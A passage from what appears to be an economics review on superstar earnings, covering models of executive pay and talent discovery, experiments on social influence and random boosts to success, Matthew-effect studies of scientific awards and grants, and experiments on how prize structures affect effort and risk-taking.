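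The rise in pay was also much smaller than the rise in audience. *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), reproduces results from an earlier version of the study. In those results, a local station multiplied the potential audience of the largest local show by about 4.5 but raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by only about 15%. In a conference poster, Koenig reported that top entertainers' audiences nearly tripled. By these estimates, doubling the audience raised pay at the 99th percentile by 11 or 12%.

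The share of entertainers' income going to the top 10% rose by a third, while the top 1%'s share almost doubled and the top 0.1%'s more than tripled. These shares are less certain than the main results because the census doesn't record exact earnings above a ceiling, so Koenig had to assume that the highest incomes follow a Pareto distribution.

The television results support Rosen's theory, but they also fit Adler's. A television station let more people watch the same performer, which in Adler's theory makes that performer more valuable to them even if others are just as talented.

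Sport makes it easier to separate talent from popularity because, as Schulze points out, performance can be measured in goals or milliseconds. A researcher could compare footballers who perform equally well but get different amounts of press coverage. The extra coverage should raise their pay in Adler's model but not in Rosen's. However, reporters may notice good play that the statistics miss, so players with equal statistics may still differ in talent. A test of convexity would also need to convert a striker's goals and a defender's tackles into a common unit, such as matches won.

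### Chief executives

Chief executives have no equivalent of a goal count, so in 2008 the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier inferred differences in executives' talent from differences in their pay. They used an assignment model, in which the best managers run the largest firms.

If talent means the percentage that a manager adds to a firm's value, the slope of pay against talent equals the value of the firm:

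change in pay = value of the firm × change in talent

Data for 1994 to 2008 that Autor reproduces show pay rising with roughly the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times as large pays about twice as much. These two relations can be used to calculate how much better the managers of larger firms must be. The table starts from an illustrative firm worth $25 billion that pays $8 million.

| Value of the firm | Chief executive's pay | Talent above that of the first executive |
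|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $8 million | 0 |
| $200 billion | $16 million | 0.012% of firm value |
| $1.6 trillion | $32 million | 0.015% of firm value |

The second executive earns $8 million more than the first, twice as much, because he can add an extra 0.012% to a firm's value. That is worth $24 million to the $200 billion firm, so it will pay the extra $8 million to keep him. It is worth only $3 million to the $25 billion firm, so that firm won't pay $8 million more to hire him.

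Pay in this model is concave in firm size but strongly convex in talent. Between the first two executives, each 0.001% of extra talent adds about $0.7 million to pay, and between the second and third, the same increase adds about $5.3 million. The model's talent gaps are tiny because a chief executive's pay is a very small fraction of a large firm's value.

However, the calculation infers this talent from pay instead of observing it, on the assumption that firms pay managers what they are worth. Scheuer and Werning mention the alternative that some chief executives take control of the board and set their own pay too high. If they did this more at large firms, the calculation would count the excess as talent. It would also count the prize in a Lazear and Rosen tournament as talent. The model also assumes convexity, because it sets the slope of pay against talent equal to firm value, which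 rises with talent.

The economist Marko Terviö, who published a similar model in 2008, acknowledged that its scales are, in Autor's summary, "essentially ordinal". Stretching the talent scale in any way and making the opposite change to the formula for output would leave the model's predictions about pay unchanged. So the figure of 0.012% has a clear meaning in dollars, but it doesn't provide the independent cardinal measure that a test of convexity needs.

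Some of the model's predictions can be tested without measuring talent. Autor argues that the model does better than the theory that pay exists mainly to give managers incentives. Larger firms are harder to monitor, so that theory predicts that their managers' wealth depends more strongly on the firm's value. But in the data, when a firm is eight times as large, a one-dollar change in its value changes the chief executive's wealth by only about a quarter as much. This is evidence against one incentive theory, but it doesn't rule out tournaments or weak boards as explanations of pay.

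The history of executive pay only partly supports the model. The pay of American chief executives tracked the stock market value of firms from 1970 to 2004, as the model predicts, but Autor notes that the relationship doesn't hold over a longer period. American chief executives also earned more than those in other countries in 2006. If that holds for firms of the same size, firm size can't fully explain their pay.

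### High pay when talent is hard to discover

Pay can also depend on how many talented people the market has found. In an example Autor bases on Terviö's later work, nobody knows an actor's talent until the actor has appeared in a film. Talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each film costs $4 million to make, and a career lasts up to 16 films. Novices are too poor to pay for their first chance.

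A film with a novice has an average quality of 50. A unit of quality must sell for $80,000 for film-makers to break even on novices. Actors whose talent turns out to be below 50 leave, because a novice would be better on average. Those above 50 can charge for the difference, and the best actor earns $4 million per film.

Now suppose that novices can borrow, and pay $1.5 million to appear in their first film. Film-makers try out more people and keep only those with a talent of at least 80. Better actors become more common, the price of quality falls to $50,000 per unit, and the best actor earns only $1 million per film.

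| Talent | Pay per film if novices can't pay | Pay per film if novices can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Leaves acting |
| 80 | $2.4 million | 0 |
| 90 | $3.2 million | $0.5 million |
| 100 | $4 million | $1 million |

In both cases, the payoff is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, and this single bend makes it convex. The best actor is equally talented in both cases, but she earns four times as much in one as in the other. Autor concludes from this line of work that discovering talent is costly, but talent itself isn't fundamentally scarce. High pay at the top could therefore partly reflect the number of good people who never got an audition.

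### How much skew needs no convexity

If pay were proportional to output, the two would be equally skewed. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* collects figures on how skewed various kinds of performance are. If everyone performed equally, the top 1% would account for 1% of the total.

| Measure | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |
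| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations of scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, for authors with at least six weeks | 46% |
| Value of startups funded by the investor Y Combinator | Over 80% |

Several of these shares come from fitted curves rather than raw counts. Daniel and Todd warn against comparing rows directly because the groups differ. A list of successful novelists, for example, leaves out almost everyone who writes novels. Daniel and Todd also count results that depend partly on luck or popularity as "performance", so the last few rows describe success rather than quality.

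Still, the table gives a rough idea of how concentrated earnings could be if pay were proportional to quality. If touring musicians' quality were as skewed as scientists' publication counts, proportional pay would give the top 1% about 4% of concert revenue, far below the 56% they took in 2003. If quality follows a lognormal distribution and luck has no effect, revenue would have to rise with roughly the fourth power of quality to produce the 56% share, and with roughly the cube to produce the 26% share of 1982.

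Luck could produce the same revenue shares without any convexity, if each musician's revenue were proportional to quality but also multiplied by a sufficiently variable random factor, such as the chance of an early hit. Hamlen's elasticity below one also suggests that voice quality, at least, explains little of the concentration.

Pay that is linear in output can still be convex in the abilities behind it, as in Shockley's account of researchers. Daniel and Todd discuss another example, the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the part that failed in the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes jobs with many steps, where failure at any one can ruin the result. If a project has ten steps, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of projects successfully. Someone who is right 95% of the time completes 60%, and someone who never errs completes them all.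 5 more points of reliability therefore add 25 points to the success rate when starting from 90%, but 40 when starting from 95%.

How common such convexity is depends on whether abilities combine by multiplying or adding. The sum of many modest differences usually has a thin tail, while their product has a heavy one. Daniel and Todd cite a meta-analysis that supports adding for job performance, but think most of the data come from ordinary jobs. They expect heavier tails in complex work such as research, but say they base this guess more on their general impressions than on the studies they reviewed.

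### Predicting who will be at the top

Employers usually agree on a salary before the work is done, so they can pay only for the performance they expect. Expected performance can be much less skewed than actual performance. Suppose performance Y is the product of a trait X, which the employer can measure, and independent luck L. Then

E[Y | X] = X × E[L]

Average luck is the same for everyone, so predicted performance is only as skewed as the trait. Lottery winnings are extremely skewed, but someone who holds twice as many tickets can expect to win only twice as much.

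The best evidence comes from science. Daniel and Todd describe a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists with long careers. In its model, a paper's citations equal the scientist's ability factor, which stays constant through a career, multiplied by luck, which is new for each paper. The top 1% of values make up 8.7% of the total for luck and 3.1% for the ability factor, so ability is no more skewed than output in ordinary jobs. Luck explains most of the variation between single papers but largely averages out over a career, so differences in total citations come mainly from the ability factor, and also from the number of papers.

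Sinatra and colleagues estimated the ability factor from a scientist's early papers. It predicted Nobel prizes better than the number of papers, which did barely better than chance. They also used it to forecast the Hirsch index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. But for about 40% of scientists with more than 70 papers, a forecast from the first 20 papers was wrong by more than two standard deviations.

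Sinatra and colleagues estimated "ability" from citations, so their estimates may include some of the Matthew effect. A constant advantage from fame would look the same as constant ability.

Talent is better measured before a career begins. Daniel and Todd cite research by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé on contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, a contestant who scored 40 would have about 2.4 times as many citations as one who scored 20. This curve is convex, but so is any log-linear fit, and a point may not represent the same difference in ability at every level.

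Even so, top mathematical performance is partly predictable years ahead. Olympiad gold medallists were about a hundred times as likely as PhD graduates of the ten best mathematics programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The practical value of such predictions is easy to exaggerate. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field such as research could multiply expected output several times. In the model of physicists' careers, scientists at the 90th percentile have only about 1.5 times the citations of those at the 80th, and about 1.2 times the ability factor. An employer who paid in proportion to the ability factor would pay a scientist at the 90th percentile about 20% more than one at the 80th.

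## Studies that hold quality fixed and vary recognition

Sinatra and colleagues couldn't separate ability from the effect of fame. To do that, researchers need to compare people or works that are equally good but differ in recognition. They can assign recognition at random, or compare winners with people who closely resemble them but didn't win.

### Songs in eight parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all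 starting at zero.

The experimenters measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group, which shows how much this audience liked it when nobody knew what others had chosen. Quality only partly decided success. If nothing else had mattered, each song would have done about equally well in all eight worlds. The songs that the first group liked most seldom flopped and those it liked least seldom became hits, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Measured by share of downloads, the best songs varied most from one world to another, so luck mattered most for the songs with the most to gain.

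Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight groups that saw the counts than in the group that didn't, and the ranked list increased the inequality.

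Salganik and colleagues plotted each song's share of downloads in the eight worlds against its share in the first group. The fitted curve bent upwards more in the second experiment. They concluded that social influence produces at least some of the convexity in the relationship between quality and success.

Downloads in the first group are themselves a reward, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the shape of the curve relating one reward to the other doesn't depend on the scale used to measure musical talent.

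The evidence for the bend is weaker, because it comes from cubic curves fitted to 48 songs, only a few of which were hits. The ranked list also made popular songs easier to find, so some visitors may have clicked on the top song because it was listed first rather than because others liked it.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the experimenters gave visitors false information about which songs were popular. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

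### Small boosts at random

Salganik and colleagues built their own market, whereas the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors gave small boosts at random on four existing websites. Healy (2014) describes their study in *success breeds success up to a point*. The figures for petitions come from a later paper, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016). The results do not count the boost itself.

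| Website | Sample | Random boost | Later result without boost | Later result with boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | 200 new projects with no donations | A donation worth a percentage of the goal | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews that the experimenters thought very helpful | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
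| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

Because the boost was assigned at random, the two groups should have been equally good on average. The boost more than doubled later donations on Kickstarter and raised positive ratings on Epinions by 31%. The difference for petitions was small enough to be due to chance.

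The experimenters also tested whether larger boosts had larger effects. They gave some Kickstarter projects nothing, some a donation from one person and some donations from four people, with each donor giving 1% of the goal. At least one other person then donated to 32% of the projects given nothing, 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The first donation therefore raised the share by 42 percentage points. The next three together raised it by only 13, an increase that could be due to chance.

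These gains had to shrink somewhat, because no percentage can go above 100. If we allow for this by assuming that donors arrive at random at a steady rate, the three percentages imply an average of 0.4, 1.3 and 2.0 later donors. Going from one early donor to four raised the average by about half, whereas it would quadruple under Price's model of citations, in which success attracts more success in proportion. This rough calculation treats all projects as equally appealing, but it suggests that later success is a concave function of early success. Van de Rijt and his co-authors concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not be able to produce extreme inequality.

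The petition experiment was inconclusive, so van de Rijt and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions of their own, all asking American states to reduce economic inequality through taxes. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. The petitions then collected an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 more signatures, respectively, leaving out people who signed more than one petition (one signed 321).

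The effect is real but tiny, since it takes about 150 early signatures to attract one more. The average number of further signatures seems to rise at an increasing rate, but each group of a hundred petitions collected only 47 to 81 of them, so the acceleration could easily be chance. The design also kept the petitions off the site's list of popular petitions, so it measured how people respond to a signature count but not the effect of the extra visibility that success usually brings.

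Early success can also change how hard the successful person tries. In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used random variation in who succeeded at a task in a laboratory contest, and found that people who succeeded early were more likely to succeed again. The contest had no audience, so the result could not be due to an audience following the crowd.

### A lucky place in the running order

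Luck plays a part in the Queen Elisabeth music competition in Brussels. Its finalists perform on six consecutive nights, two a night, in an order drawn by lot. The economists Glejser and Heyndels found that musicians who play later in the week rank higher on average, and that the second performer of the night does better than the first.

Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the randomly drawn order of play to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or merely goes to better pianists. Suppose those who play late rank two places higher on average than those who play early, and later make 10% more recordings. Because the draw is unrelated to talent, the extra recordings must come from the better rank, and each place adds about 5%. Economists call this method instrumental variables.

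*Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier version of the study, used data from eleven competitions and concluded that high scores increase later success. The method assumes that playing late helps a musician's career only by improving their rank. That assumption would fail if more concert agents came on the last night, because late performers would also gain from being heard by them. The sample of 132 musicians, twelve finalists from each competition, is also small for a method that uses only the part of their ranking due to the draw.

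To test for convexity, we would need to know whether moving from second place to first is worth more than moving from sixth to fifth. We can't learn that from an average effect per place.

A high rank may also matter more to some audiences than to others. Another study followed musicians who entered many competitions and found that winning the audience's prize predicted winning later competitions, but coming first with the jury did not. Later juries, at least, don't seem to have simply followed earlier ones.

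### Papers written before the award

Scientific awards often come with money, which can improve the winner's later work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation, appoints leading life scientists as investigators and gives them large research budgets, usually for ten years or more. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) therefore looked only at papers that investigators had published before their appointment. The award couldn't change these papers, so any later rise in citations should reflect a change in how other scientists saw them.

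For each paper by a future HHMI investigator, they looked for a match by one of 2,375 scientists who had won an early-career prize but not an HHMI appointment. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and the scientist in the same position on the author list. They also had to have been cited at nearly the same rate until the year before the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

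Across all the papers, the appointment raised citations only slightly and briefly. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed almost no gain. Papers published the year before it received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their matches, which averaged 68. This increase of about a third was enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

The gain was larger where quality was harder to judge. It was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals and was concentrated among papers that covered new topics or drew on distant fields. Younger and less eminent winners also gained more. These patterns fit Merton's account, in which scientists rely on reputation because they can't read everything.

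Azoulay and colleagues also compared papers that investigators wrote after their appointment with papers by scientists who had similar records. The investigators' papers got about 12% more citations. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of the difference, which suggests that many of the investigators' papers were better and that the first comparison overstates the effect of recognition.

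A weakness of the main result is that the gain is largest where the matching is least informative. A paper published only a year before the award has had little time to attract citations, so two papers with equal counts may still differ in quality, and the selection committee may have recognised the better ones before everyone else did. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations didn't come mainly from the scientific elite who supply the committee's members. This makes it unlikely that committee members were citing their own choices, but they may still have been good judges of quality.

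Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of engineers who set standards for the internet. The engineers circulate their proposals by email, and the announcements sometimes shortened the list of authors to "et al." more or less at random. Hiding a well-known author's name made people less likely to download the proposal, compared with hiding an unknown author's name. Since the shortening was unrelated to the proposal's quality, the name itself must have attracted readers.

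### Grants just above and below the line

In the Netherlands, recent PhDs can apply for an early-career grant of €250,000. Reviewers score the applications, and everyone above a cutoff gets a grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two applicants just above each cutoff with the two just below it. Before the decision, the two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations.

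| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Four years after the decision, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the early-career grant itself. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much of this funding as the losers.

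Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this estimate, the difference in applications explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. But the losers who applied again chose to do so, and they may not have been typical.

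The early-career grant caused no jump in publications, citations or the Hirsch index. Bol and colleagues therefore think that later panels were more impressed by applicants who had already won a grant, though they also mention that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where early-career medical grants increased later research income but had no other effect on academic output overall. Among women, however, those who won a grant improved their citations more than those who didn't.

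Researchers have since repeated the Dutch analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early-career winners and 15% of losers later won another grant. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, and far smaller than the 16 points found in the Netherlands.

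The replication also used a statistical model to estimate each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. In the model's estimates for applicants of average quality, 36% of winners and 29% of losers had applied again within five years. Winning did not raise later review scores. If that is right, early grants lead to later ones mainly by encouraging people to keep applying, and panels show little favouritism towards earlier winners. The Dutch results had suggested that such favouritism also played a part. Most of the programmes in the replication had no strict cutoff, so its near-miss comparison was less clean than the Dutch one.

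The replication also casts doubt on the idea that failure makes scientists better. In 2019, Wang and colleagues reported that, among researchers who later applied again, narrow losers had written more highly cited papers in the meantime than narrow winners. This difference could arise even if losing improved nobody. Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 weak researchers. If every winner reapplies but only the strong losers do, the losers who reapply will look better on average. The replication found the same difference among people who reapplied, but not among everyone near the cutoff.

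### From a jump to a curve

The Dutch gap of €180,000 shows that winning increased later funding for applicants close to the cutoff, but it does not show that the payoff is convex. The best and worst applicants differed by about €450,000 in later funding, so the rest of that difference must have built up gradually across the ranks. But apart from the jump at the cutoff, neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly, and ranks order applicants without measuring how far apart they are.

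To see what else we would need to know, write the average reward at quality q as

w(q) = b(q) + p(q)g(q)

where b is the reward without the award, p is the chance of winning it and g is how much winning adds. A near-miss comparison estimates g at the cutoff. The shape of the payoff also depends on b, on how p rises with quality, and on whether g is the same for everyone.

If b is linear and winning adds the same amount for everyone, the payoff curves only where p does. When p is S-shaped, as in the tournament models, the payoff is convex for applicants who will probably lose, which is most of them in a typical competition, and concave for those who will probably win.

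The HHMI results suggest that g falls as a scientist becomes better known. Suppose an eminent scientist's papers would get 100 citations without the award and a less eminent scientist's would get 60. If winning adds 5 citations for the first and 25 for the second, the gap between the two winners shrinks from 40 citations to 20. But the award also opens a gap of 25 citations between the less eminent winner and an equally good scientist who didn't win.

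Merton's Matthew effect can therefore be real without making the payoff convex at the top. Awards steepen that part of the curve only if the best people gain more from winning than others do, or if their chance of winning rises at an increasing rate as they improve. In the HHMI study, more eminent scientists appeared to gain less from the award, although the study measured eminence by past citations, which are partly a form of recognition.

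### What happens to work nearby

An award may also affect people who never competed for it. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart started from 1,950 papers that 393 new HHMI investigators had published shortly before their appointment. For each one, they used the related-articles feature of PubMed, a database of medical research, to find an average of 27 earlier papers on similar subjects. They compared each of these earlier papers with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

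Until the appointment, citations to the neighbours and to the comparison papers followed almost the same trend. Afterwards, the neighbours' citation rate fell by about 7% relative to the comparison papers, and on average the gap kept widening. The effect was weaker or reversed for some groups of papers, depending on the authors' links to the winner and on how new and prominent the field was.

A 7% loss is small for one paper but adds up across a field. If 27 neighbouring papers would otherwise get four citations a year each, together they lose between seven and eight a year. In the earlier study, the investigators' most recent papers gained about 2.4 citations a year and their older papers gained almost nothing, so the winner's gain is too small to account for the whole loss. Reschke and colleagues argue that other scientists leave the area to the winner and work on something else.

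Part of the decline could have a less troubling cause. HHMI investigators receive substantial research funding, and their new discoveries may make older papers on the topic less useful. Comparing papers written before the award keeps the quality of those papers fixed, but it doesn't control for later progress in the field.

Whole topics seem to gain from prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi reported in 2021 that research topics associated with a prize grew faster after the award. The neighbours could still lose, because a topic can attract many new papers while its older ones attract fewer citations. In that case, a prize would help people about to enter a field more than those who had already worked in it.

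### Winners after the prize

Winning a prize might lead people to work more or to relax. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40, with other outstanding mathematicians who could have won it. The two groups published at similar rates until the medal, after which the winners published less. Some of the decline came from winners taking time to move into subjects they didn't know well. This lowers their productivity if it is measured by number of papers, though a mathematician with a secure reputation may be the right person to try something new.

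Economists who win the John Bates Clark Medal, an American award, seem to respond differently. *Does The John Bates Clark Medal Boost Subsequent Productivity And Citation Success?* (2013) compared each winner with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of economists whose earlier records together resembled the winner's. Winners later published more and attracted more citations than their synthetic controls.

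These results may reflect real differences between the two medals, but they could also come from how committees choose. People picked at an unusually productive moment will tend to publish less afterwards even without a medal, while a committee that is good at spotting people whose best work lies ahead will tend to see them publish more. Matching on past output doesn't fully remove either problem. Fame also takes up time. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that Nobel laureates faced heavy demands, such as requests to give speeches.

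Book prizes can lower readers' opinions of the winners. The sociologists Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared readers' online ratings of prizewinning books with ratings of books that were only shortlisted, and found that the winners' ratings fell more after the announcement. One explanation is that people expect more from a prizewinner and are disappointed. A prize may also attract readers who would not normally choose that kind of book.

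This complicates the use of ratings to measure quality. In Adler's model, fame makes audiences rate a star too highly, but here the award has the opposite effect. A researcher who used ratings from after the prize would underestimate the winners' quality and might conclude that the jury had rewarded mediocre books. Ratings from before the announcement would avoid any bias caused by this prize.

### Where the top science prizes go

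Findings from a few awards may not apply to prizes in general. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, screened about 2,700 international science prizes and selected the 99 most prestigious. They ranked them by combining expert ratings, Wikipedia page views, news coverage, prize money and age. Half of the 99 were established after 1980, and a third after 2000.

Only three of the 99 top prizes are for early- or mid-career researchers. The HHMI study found that less eminent winners gained the most, and the Dutch study covered recent PhD graduates. If the effect of winning does shrink as a scientist becomes better known, most of the top prizes change their winners' reputations relatively little. Late-career prizes could still have other benefits, such as attracting students to a field or encouraging younger scientists who hope to win one.

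Some fields also offer much better chances of recognition than others. Physics and astronomy receive about five of these top awards a year for every thousand researchers at leading American universities, while computer science receives about 1.4. Psychology has no prize of its own on the list. Two equally good scientists could therefore have very different chances of becoming famous, as in Merton's story of the forty-first chair. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who began work in 1973 on the rules that let computers on different networks communicate. No Nobel prize covers this work, and they received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, only in 2005.

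Prize money explains little of a prize's prestige. The Fields Medal ranks fifth on the list but pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars, while the average across the 99 prizes is $306,000 per winner. Among prizes of the same age, one that pays twice as much gets only about 13% more news coverage (an elasticity of about 0.18). Some of this small difference may exist because prestigious prizes attract richer donors.

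The 99 prizes honour about 162 people a year, fewer than two per prize. When a discovery is the work of fifty people, a typical prize leaves out nearly all of them. Some of those left out may have contributed as much as the winners. The published studies of near misses would not include them, because those studies cover people who applied for an award or won a lesser one.

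## Studies that vary the prize: effort, risk and entry

A prize can affect many more people than it rewards, because many people compete for it. The cleanest evidence on how they respond comes from experiments that divide the same sum in different ways, so that only the division changes. Sports records usually show the effects of other changes, such as an increase in every prize or the entry of a much stronger rival.

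### $15,000 for one winner or ten

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a weekend software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a biotechnology company. Contestants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access expensive medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up competed as 93 individuals and 39 teams. After sign-up, the organisers randomly assigned half of these 132 entrants to each of two prize schedules.

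In one group, the best project won the whole $15,000, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's yearly income. In the other, the top four projects won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each. Contestants competed only against others in their own group. Three judges scored each project without knowing which group it came from.

| | Ten prizes | One prize | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
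|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 30% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Overall quality (higher is better) | 2.43 | 2.74 | 0.23 |
| Novelty (higher is better) | 2.61 | 3.21 | 0.04 |

Projects competing for the single prize scored 23% higher on novelty. Scores did not differ reliably on the other four criteria, which included how well the software worked and how easy it was to use. If the criteria were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. But Graff Zivin and Lyons had a clear hypothesis in advance only for novelty, so the finding deserves more weight than that figure suggests.

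A single prize might encourage novelty because it gives no reward for competent but ordinary work. In the ten-prize group, only 20 contestants submitted anything, so half of those who did won money, and a competent but ordinary project was a fairly safe way to earn $600.

The results fit the idea that top-heavy prizes encourage bold choices, but they give less support to models in which contestants choose their own risk. Those models predict that a single prize will spread out performance. The published standard errors instead imply that overall quality varied less with one prize (a standard deviation of about 0.70) than with ten (0.94), though with only 42 projects this difference could easily be chance. The more cautious half of contestants also responded to the single prize about as much as the rest. In the longer version of the paper, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) report that novelty was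 22% higher among the cautious half and 25% higher among the others.

Fang, Noe and Strack's model predicts that sharing the prize money will increase effort if costs are convex. The similar numbers of submissions are not evidence of such an increase, but they don't rule it out, because the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 16 points and the experimenters didn't observe how hard people worked.

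Teams may have responded more than individuals. Teams were 23 percentage points more likely to submit a project when there was one prize, while individuals were 6 points less likely. Neither difference is reliable by itself, and the evidence that the two groups responded differently is borderline.

### Dividing the money in the laboratory

A single prize did worse when the task was solving mazes, which leaves less room for originality. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber found that people solved the fewest mazes when pay didn't depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. This contradicts models in which a single prize always maximises effort, and fits those in which the cost of effort is convex or contestants differ in ability.

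The difference was largest when contestants knew how many mazes they and the others had solved in an earlier round. Someone who learns that she is fifth best out of six has little reason to compete for a single prize, but may still try for a fourth prize. However, some people claimed to have solved more mazes than they had, and they exaggerated most when there were several graded prizes.

An experiment by the economist Yan Lau also suggests that it matters how close people are to a prize. Participants memorised material over several rounds, and Lau changed the prizes between rounds. A larger prize increased effort. Low performers tried harder when Lau moved the cutoff for winning closer to them and eased off when he moved it further away. High performers didn't respond in this way. In Olszewski and Siegel's account, people just below a prize compete for it while those above it can relax,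 which fits the result for low performers better than the result for high performers.

Weaker contestants don't always give up when the theory predicts they will. In a 1987 experiment with 225 paid undergraduates, Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt found that evenly matched contestants put in about as much effort as the theory predicted. In uneven contests, the disadvantaged contestants tried harder than predicted.

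One reason may be that people value winning as well as the money. An organiser can divide a prize in proportion to performance or hold a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to performance. Both give the same average reward, so contestants who care only about average income should try equally hard in each. In a laboratory comparison, participants tried harder in the lottery than under the proportional division, and their earnings were lower and more unequal. A contest won outright by the best performer drew even more effort, as the theory predicts. If people enjoy winning, first place is worth more to them than its prize money, so their actual payoffs are more top-heavy than the organiser's list of prizes.

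### Choosing a gamble

Fang, Ke and colleagues tested their model of risk-taking on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, and each marker added a 1% chance of drawing that score. A budget kept the average score at 9 or below. A student could play safe by putting every marker on 9, or gamble by putting many on 0 and a few on high scores. A computer then drew a score for each student and awarded prizes by rank. Students played 20 rounds, and one round chosen at random determined their pay.

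The table shows the five schedules for groups of four, with 48 students facing each. The prizes always added up to 400, and the last prize was always 10.

| Prizes | Standard deviation predicted | Standard deviation observed | Skewness predicted | Skewness observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
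| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

Students took more risk when more of the money went to the top, and the model correctly predicted the full ranking of prize schemes by risk. Scores were more than twice as spread out under winner-take-all as when everyone but the last player got the same prize.

Moderately convex prizes had much less effect than the model predicts. Scores under the second schedule were only slightly more spread out than under evenly spaced prizes, and the difference could be due to chance. The predicted positive skew did not appear. Most of the extra gambling came from giving everything above the minimum to the winner.

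Adding losers also encouraged risk. The standard deviation was 6.2 when two players competed for prizes of 370 and 10, and 9.2 when there were four players, three of whom received 10. But enlarging the two-player contest to six players with three winners didn't increase the standard deviation, although the model predicts that it should.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that convex prizes encourage gambling, because the experimenters could see the gamble each student chose and didn't have to infer it from a few results. It doesn't show how prizes affect effort, since it fixed the average score students could achieve.

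### Golfers and prize money

Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, tested whether prize money affected players' effort in 39 tournaments on the 1984 American men's professional golf tour. Total prize money ranged from $200,000 to $800,000, but every tournament divided it in almost the same way. The winner got 18%, the runner-up 10.8% and the third-placed player 6.8%. An extra $100,000 in prize money therefore widened the gap between first and second by $7,200.

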